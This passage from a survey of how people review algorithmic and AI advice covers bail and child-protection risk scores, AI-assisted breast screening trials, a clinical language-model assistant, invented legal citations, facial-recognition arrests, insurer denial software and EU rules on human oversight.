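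The finding is strong evidence that overrides don't prove filtering, at least in bail decisions. It also counts against taking discretion away from every judge, since the best tenth add something the algorithm lacks. To keep only the useful overrides, a court would have to know which judges make them, and a judge's record may be too short to tell skill from luck.

The Dane County judge seems to have done better than the algorithm's recommendations, whereas most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than theirs. The Dane County judge may just be better than most judges. The studies also measure performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe Angelova and colleagues' measure as misconduct among released defendants, while their own also counts needless cash bail, on which the Dane County recommendations did badly.

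### Advice as cover for the judge

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested whether public scrutiny makes judges use algorithms more carefully, by studying judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they went back to their usual practice, and misconduct before trial had hardly changed.

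One explanation is that voters hear about released defendants who commit robberies but not about those jailed unnecessarily. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain therefore risks less blame than one who rejects it.

Advice can also protect judges who make lenient decisions. Kentucky bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which allowed Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of the advice from that of the risk prediction. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions in this study changed although the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces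 the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant misbehaves.

If Albright is right, some of what looks like automation bias has little to do with trust in the algorithm. A judge might doubt a recommendation and follow it anyway because that is safer for her. Training her to spot the algorithm's errors wouldn't help much, because she could notice an error and still not want to be the person who overruled the tool.

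American immigration officers continued to follow a tool's advice on whether to detain or release immigrants even after it stopped recommending release in June 2017. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors partly offset this by overruling more of the officers' releases. The people in custody presumably didn't suddenly become more dangerous, so the officers seem to have deferred to the tool, or perhaps to the policy behind it. The study doesn't show how many of the detentions were mistakes.

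### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions close to those of an experiment in which researchers deliberately plant errors. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, mainly by estimating the chance that a child would be placed in foster care or that someone would report the family again. The tool flagged the cases with the highest foster-care risk as "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. After the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had been giving the tool zeros in place of some facts about the families.

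De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown. Workers had taken the tool into account, because although they investigated around 45% of reports both before and after its launch, the share they investigated among cases that warranted the mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%.

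The workers had not followed the tool blindly either. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They also investigated cases that should have had the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

Departing from the low scores seems to have helped. When workers investigated reports in the 11-to-15 range, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is only a rough check because it leaves out the families that workers chose not to investigate.

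Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases it flagged as mandatory. Some of the mistakenly flagged cases were probably close to the cutoff and would have led to an investigation anyway. But 57% is well above the overall investigation rate of 45%, so the mistaken flags may have caused some needless investigations.

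The hotline study is good evidence that experienced people can catch serious errors at work, but these errors were relatively easy to catch because workers could still look up the correct records in the county's data system. They therefore often had information that was missing from the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

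The recalculated scores show what the tool should have displayed, not a family's actual risk. A few inputs may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as officials later identifying a different perpetrator. If an investigation turned up the new information, the corrected score would make the decision to investigate look better informed than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

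### A child-protection trial where few followed the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score for a random half of the families. The score ran from 1 to 20 and rated the risk that a child would go into foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation. Using the score was optional, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

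Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so Grimon and Mills could follow all 4,681 children through hospital records. Children whose families had been assigned to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though another trial of this size could still change the conclusion.

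The teams didn't investigate more families overall or look into high-scoring children more often than before, so by that measure they hardly followed the score. But they chose better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm when the score was available, by 0.06 standard deviations. Since the two groups of families were alike at the start, this suggests that the teams got better at recognising which children were safe, although the estimate is only marginally significant.

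Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score didn't have to piece together a family's past, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Siblings, custody and words such as "new" and "prior" came up slightly more often in meeting notes for families with a score. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The explanation is reasonable, but the changes in wording were small, and the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

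The trial is therefore evidence that professionals can benefit from a score without deferring to it. It provides less evidence about filtering, because the score predicted a risk rather than recommending a decision, so the teams had no list of wrong suggestions to reject. The teams also always had information that the score left out. The Dane County judge may have had less such information, which might be one reason the recommendation didn't help there.

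Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with the score did better than the score could have done alone. Their estimates point that way, but the difference isn't statistically significant under realistic assumptions. The comparison favored the score, however, because it assumed that cancelling an investigation on the basis of the score would never have left a child worse off. Requiring the teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would probably have added little. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams lacked the score and about 0.1 above when they had it.

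### Selective adherence

Officials may also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and override it when it doesn't. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) cites an article on public-sector decisions in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss this *selective adherence* alongside automation bias. An official who does this exercises judgment on every case, so an overall override rate won't reveal the pattern.

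Suppose a tool wrongly marks 20 people as high-risk in each of two equally large groups. An official accepts 90% of these marks for one group and 60% for the other. She rejects a quarter of the tool's errors overall, but 18 people in the first group and 12 in the second are still wrongly treated as high-risk. Because the tool made the same number of errors in each group, the difference comes from the official's review.

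An earlier study by Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the gap between Black and white defendants in jail grew after Kentucky introduced risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more. In a talk on Virginia, Stevenson also reported racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them. The difference in overrides shows that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though it doesn't prove that judges were acting on a stereotype, since they may have known other facts about the defendants.

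Child-protection workers show a different pattern. In Allegheny County, investigations of cases that warranted the mandatory flag rose for both Black and white children after the launch, slightly more for white children. In Colorado, teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. A low score may have made the teams question an assumption they would otherwise have acted on, which is the opposite of selective adherence. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. An earlier draft of the Colorado paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of gaps in child harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software error,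 and in the corrected analysis the narrowing could be due to chance.

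## Trials and field studies of AI advice in working clinics

Doctors usually learn more about their mistakes than judges do, because a disease they miss tends to become apparent later. In breast screening, radiologists *recall* a woman for further tests if her mammogram looks suspicious, and a biopsy can then show whether she has cancer. If they clear a woman who has cancer, the disease may be diagnosed before her next screening. This is called an *interval cancer*, and a cancer registry will record it. Researchers can therefore count false alarms fairly soon and many missed cancers within about two years.

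### Software before deep learning

For about 30 years, radiologists have used *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image. Its developers had to define in advance which shapes, sizes and textures it should look for (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*).

Computer-aided detection (CAD) helped less in practice than its early supporters had hoped. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues. Radiologists in that study found 1.57 in situ cancers per 1,000 mammograms after CAD was introduced, up from 1.17, but no more invasive cancers. In situ cancers haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and some never would, so finding more of them is a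 doubtful benefit. The increase may also have been due to chance. CAD also raised false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

Newer programs use deep learning, which finds useful features by itself from labelled examples. Lång and colleagues' trial used Transpara, whose developers used more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Transpara also rates the overall risk of each examination. The researchers limited its marks to about the riskiest 30% of examinations, because more marks might have distracted the radiologists and caused false alarms.

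### A risk score before the first look

That trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

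The radiologists saw the score in their worklist before they opened the images. For scores of 8 to 10, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and switched the marks on. The riskiest 1% of examinations carried an extra flag, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the score before making their judgment and the marks afterward. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the score first to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. This is reasonable if the scores are good, as they were in this trial. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 examinations with a score of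 10, but in only about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7.

The table combines the trial's screening results, from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), with its final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

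| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings, which is strong evidence of a net benefit for the screening service. The evidence on interval cancers is less clear, with rates implying about 82 with AI and 93 without (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced them.

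Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, some might never have harmed anyone, and chance may explain part of the gap. Unlike with CAD, most of the additional cancers (53 of 76) were invasive. But there were 33 more grade I invasive cancers, the least aggressive kind, so earlier detection won't have helped all of these women.

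The trial compared two ways of running a service, so it can't isolate the effect of the advice. Transpara determined which images a second radiologist would read, and it also influenced the radiologists through its scores and marks. The overall results also don't show what happened when Transpara was wrong. To calculate the harm from its misses, researchers would need to know how often radiologists in the control group found the cancers that Transpara would have scored as low-risk, but nobody ran it on the control group's images during the trial.

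Because the false-alarm rate hadn't risen, Lång and colleagues inferred in their early report that the scores had caused no harmful automation bias. But that rate only reflects errors of commission. A radiologist who relaxes when she sees a low score will miss cancers without raising any false alarms. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence, and they are reassuring about the service as a whole.

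A Swedish cancer charity, a confederation of regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial but had no part in its design or analysis. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, provided technical support. Lång, the principal investigator, was also one of the 16 radiologists reading the images and knew the early results before enrolment ended.

### A tag before the reading and an alert after it

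In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, who helps decide whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in this programme. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it.

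The software gave advice at two points. Before the radiologist opened an examination, the worklist tagged it "normal" if the program had rated it clearly unsuspicious, as it did for 57% of women. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the program gave no warning unless the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. An alert called the *safety net* then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to keep or change her decision.

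A safety net of this kind appears only when a radiologist has found nothing, so it can't lead her to dismiss a cancer she has found. At worst, it causes an unnecessary recall. A "normal" tag, however, could discourage her from looking properly.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. But about 60% of the additional cancers were in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. In that respect, the German results look more like the CAD results than the Swedish ones do.

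PRAIM is also weaker evidence than MASAI because it did not randomly assign women to groups. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and the rest in their usual software, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The unadjusted rates were close, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported gain depends on the correction for this habit. Eisemann and colleagues tried several other corrections and got similar results. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which makes the AI software.

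The evidence for the safety net is more direct. Its alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their decision 1,077 times (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably true of many of them, but a second radiologist also read every examination and might have caught some. Here the program checked the radiologist for errors, the reverse of what the filtering claim describes, although the radiologist still had to decide which alerts to believe.

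### Warnings that radiologists rejected

A smaller German study hid the AI's result for longer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used the AI system Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. Neither of the two radiologists saw its result while reading. If Transpara gave the highest risk score, the case went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had found nothing. The radiologists could see the AI's marks only at that meeting.

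The table compares how often women in the three studies were recalled after a warning. The first row covers the first 80,000 women in MASAI, and the last row gives differences between totals that Lehnen and colleagues report.

| Study | Warning | Warnings | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Extra-high-risk flag, visible before the reading | 490 | 189 (39%) | 136 |
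| Eisemann and colleagues | Alert after a radiologist had found nothing | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | High score after both radiologists had found nothing | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |

In all of these studies, most warnings did not lead to a recall, even in Sweden, where the radiologists had been told to recall nearly all the flagged women. The warnings aren't fully comparable, because the Swedish flags include many cancers the radiologist would have noticed anyway, while the German warnings came only after someone had decided the image looked normal.

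This is good evidence that radiologists don't simply follow the software. Hernström and colleagues add that Transpara gave its highest score, 10, to 7.2% of women in the AI group, but radiologists recalled only 2.1%. They take this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. The comparison somewhat overstates the radiologists' independence, because a score of 10 was a reason to get a second reading, not a recommendation to recall.

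It is much harder to tell whether the radiologists rejected the right warnings, because most women whose warnings were rejected had no further tests. This is the selective labels problem again. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings. If 2% of those women had cancer, about 23 of the rejected warnings were correct, but the true figure could be much lower or higher. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

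Accepting more warnings would also lead to more recalls that find no cancer. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the third reader led to 149 additional recalls for ten additional cancers. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a relatively slow-growing type. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) also added an AI to two human readers, in Hungary. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reported between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Their affiliations include Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops such software.

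### Cancers behind a "normal" reading

The warnings in the table can't help a woman whose cancer the program has rated as harmless. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. In each case, a radiologist corrected an AI error that nobody else was likely to correct, because only one radiologist read those images. This count doesn't show how many more cancers the radiologists missed.

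PRAIM provides better evidence on this question because the AI also rated the control group's examinations, without showing those radiologists its ratings. The rates in the table are calculated from Eisemann and colleagues' case counts.

| Examinations the program rated "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
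| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found these cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. This shortfall is consistent with the "normal" tag leading radiologists to overlook cancers, but it is barely statistically significant. Radiologists who could see the tag also sent just as many of these women to a consensus meeting and recalled slightly more of them, which counts against that explanation. The radiologists' choice of software may also have put women with different risks into the two groups.

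Even if the tag caused 16 missed cancers, the safety net helped find 204, so a hospital that looked only at the total number of cancers found would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference makes sense because clearly normal images take less time to read, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so reading speed doesn't show whether the radiologists decided independently either.

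Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers but avoided 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. On these figures, the human check on "normal" ratings corrected very few errors and caused many false alarms, though a woman with one of those 20 cancers would probably think it worthwhile.

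In the third-reader study, Transpara missed 13 of the 115 cancers that Lehnen and colleagues recorded, including one for which it had flagged the wrong breast. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The radiologists necessarily found all 13, because the study could not count cancers that everyone had missed. They also didn't know that Transpara had given most of these women lower scores. In the Nottingham reading experiment, when the software's results were on the screen, the median reader found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed.

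People and AI also miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one program on past mammograms. The newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, so no reader could have caught them.

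*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with earlier breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy, and reported 18 cancers found after a normal screening result. The AI had given eight of these examinations a low risk score. In the ten with higher scores, it had marked the cancer in three and another part of the breast in seven, so a radiologist who trusted the marks in those seven would have looked in the wrong place.

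### Checking decisions in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a similar safety net for general medicine. Their 2025 study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a language-model assistant called AI Consult, which reviewed their entries in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal meant a potentially serious problem. The clinician had to read AI Consult's comment before continuing, but could keep her decision.

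Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the groups. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The clinics had to actively encourage staff to use the assistant, so a clinic that only installed it might see less benefit.

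These percentages are also net effects, so they don't show how many new errors the assistant caused. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, had an interest in the outcome, which is another reason to want independent trials.

### After months of use

The benefit of AI may change as clinicians get used to it. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection grew from about 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the scores and came to trust them more, though chance may explain part of the rise. More trust helps when the scores are right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into overreliance if studies convince people that the system is safe.

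Some software marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the share with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with the software. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

In a separate before-and-after study, doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in their work. Other things may have changed over the same period, so this is limited evidence that the doctors lost skill. If they did, comparisons between assisted and unassisted doctors would become misleading, since the AI would appear to help more each year partly because the doctors were getting worse without it.

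Clinicians may also fail to notice that a system is poor. Sánchez reports that a model already in use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did badly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the first as riskier only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor can spot an alert that is plainly wrong for the patient in front of her, but she would need outcomes from many patients to tell a model that scores 63% from one that scores 80%.

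## Documented errors that passed human sign-off, and how law defines real review

Studies count errors across many decisions but rarely show how a particular one passed human review. Court records and news reports sometimes describe what the person responsible for checking an AI's output saw, what they did with it, and how somebody eventually found the mistake.

### Court filings with invented citations

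In March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Their client was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and they needed precedents to show that he hadn't sued too late. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) set out what each lawyer had checked.

Steven Schwartz wrote the brief. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". It gave him summaries and excerpts but no full decisions. He knew of free websites where he could look up citations. He looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but still relied on it in a submission to the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for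 "flow" and grammar but opened none of the cited decisions, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Looking up a citation takes a few minutes. Avianca's lawyers checked the citations and told the court within two weeks that they couldn't find most of the cases. The text of *Varghese* that ChatGPT produced also had signs that the case was fake, since it starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline wouldn't let him board.

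Schwartz testified that he never imagined ChatGPT could invent a case, so he assumed the cases he couldn't find were unpublished or hard to get. If that is true, he explained away contrary evidence because he trusted the software, which is a clear example of automation bias. But Castel disbelieved parts of his account and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, so it is uncertain what Schwartz believed.

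Larger firms with formal checks have made the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a judge for a filing with invented citations. Staff hadn't followed the firm's rules on using AI, and a second review missed the errors. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* reports that the opposing law firm caught them.

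In two court cases, people had done some checking, but an AI changed the text afterwards. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings, new tech tools aim to keep* (2026) reports that lawyers at a Maryland firm said they had researched real cases in a legal database, but an AI editing tool then introduced errors into the brief. The firm stopped using the tool on documents with citations.

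Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most of those people were representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is not a count of lawyers who failed to check.

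The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, though he may still find more from those weeks. He told Robert that the decline was largely due to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline doesn't show that people have become better at checking.

### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

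Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of faces. The program returns one or more people who look similar, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest any of them.

A casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. The police officer had evidence against the match, because Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in a different name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and identify him by his fingerprints. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. Checking with that department might have settled whether the licence was genuine. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition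 by Reno police* quotes Killinger's complaint, which says the officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that he had none.

Reno's police had no policy on such matches, but having one may not be enough. Under police policy in Florence, Kentucky, a face recognition match was only a lead. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, alleges that a detective relied on a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

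Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a facial recognition match without checking her travel or financial records, and ignored a neck tattoo that the suspect in the footage didn't have. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which draws on Fox News, also reports that Fargo acknowledged errors in its investigation. West Fargo officers therefore seem to have stopped an error that the Fargo detective let through, although both departments had the same match.

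Judges have to approve arrest warrants, but they can only weigh the evidence in the application. Police in Florida wrongly arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child. He alleges that the investigating officer left out evidence that pointed to his innocence. A facial recognition program had listed him as one of several possible matches, and he lived more than 300 miles from the scene. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition in*, his complaint says the officer treated the possible match as a near-certain identification.

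Some evidence that seems to corroborate a facial recognition match isn't independent of it. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020, *New York Times*) describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. After a program matched his licence photograph to blurry footage from the shop, detectives put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had only watched the footage picked him out. The program had selected Williams because he looked like the thief, so anyone comparing his face with the footage was likely to make the same mistake. Checking for an alibi would have been a much better test because it wouldn't have depended on what he looked like.

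### Insurance claims denied in bulk

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. If the two didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the company's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

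A real check would have required opening the patient's records, but a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors didn't do this and could sign off 50 denials in about ten seconds. One patient, Nicholas van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer judged the test medically necessary. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software that sped up payments, and that it didn't stop anyone getting care because patients had already had the tests. But patients could still be billed for those tests, and whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to what the doctors did.

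The main obstacle to checking at Cigna was volume, but staff at UnitedHealth, another insurer, were reportedly under pressure not to disagree with the software. Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported that managers wanted patients' rehabilitation stays to end within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide and that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. But employees have little freedom to reject a prediction when their manager treats each departure from it as a failing, even if the company calls it a guide.

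### No rate, but some recurring conditions

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often human review fails. Suppose lawyers receive 100,000 invented citations and catch 99%, or receive 2,000 and catch half. In both cases 1,000 reach the courts, and a database of court decisions would look the same. The clerk in Louisiana and the officers in West Fargo each stopped an error, but the public knows about them only because somebody else then let an error through.

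Published cases also omit many failures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) notes that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions are hard to find. Facial recognition has led to at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Defendants can't challenge a match they don't know about, and Attack of the Fanboy also reports that a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes.

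The cases are more useful as evidence of the conditions in which review fails. Cigna's doctors had too many claims and almost no time for each. According to The Straits Times, time pressure also recurs among the lawyers in Charlotin's database. In Reno, a new officer who doubted the match would have had to disobey his supervisor, and at UnitedHealth an employee could reportedly lose her job for disagreeing. LoDuca trusted his colleague, who trusted ChatGPT, so neither of the two people responsible for the brief read the cases. However, nobody has collected a comparable set of successes, so these conditions may be just as common where review works.

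### When a score is itself the decision

European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. Companies could try to avoid this rule by having a person sign each decision. Official guidance, quoted by Holm and colleagues, therefore requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider "all the relevant data". A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file doesn't meet that standard.

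The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been denied a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

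The ruling allows such scoring only in certain circumstances, for example where national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or on the person's explicit consent must let that person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

This makes the actual influence of a suggestion matter more than its label. But the Court didn't say how much influence is too much. A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but a bank that refuses 700 is a harder case. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove careful review, since officials' overrides of an algorithm are sometimes no better than random.

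### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations to human decision-makers.

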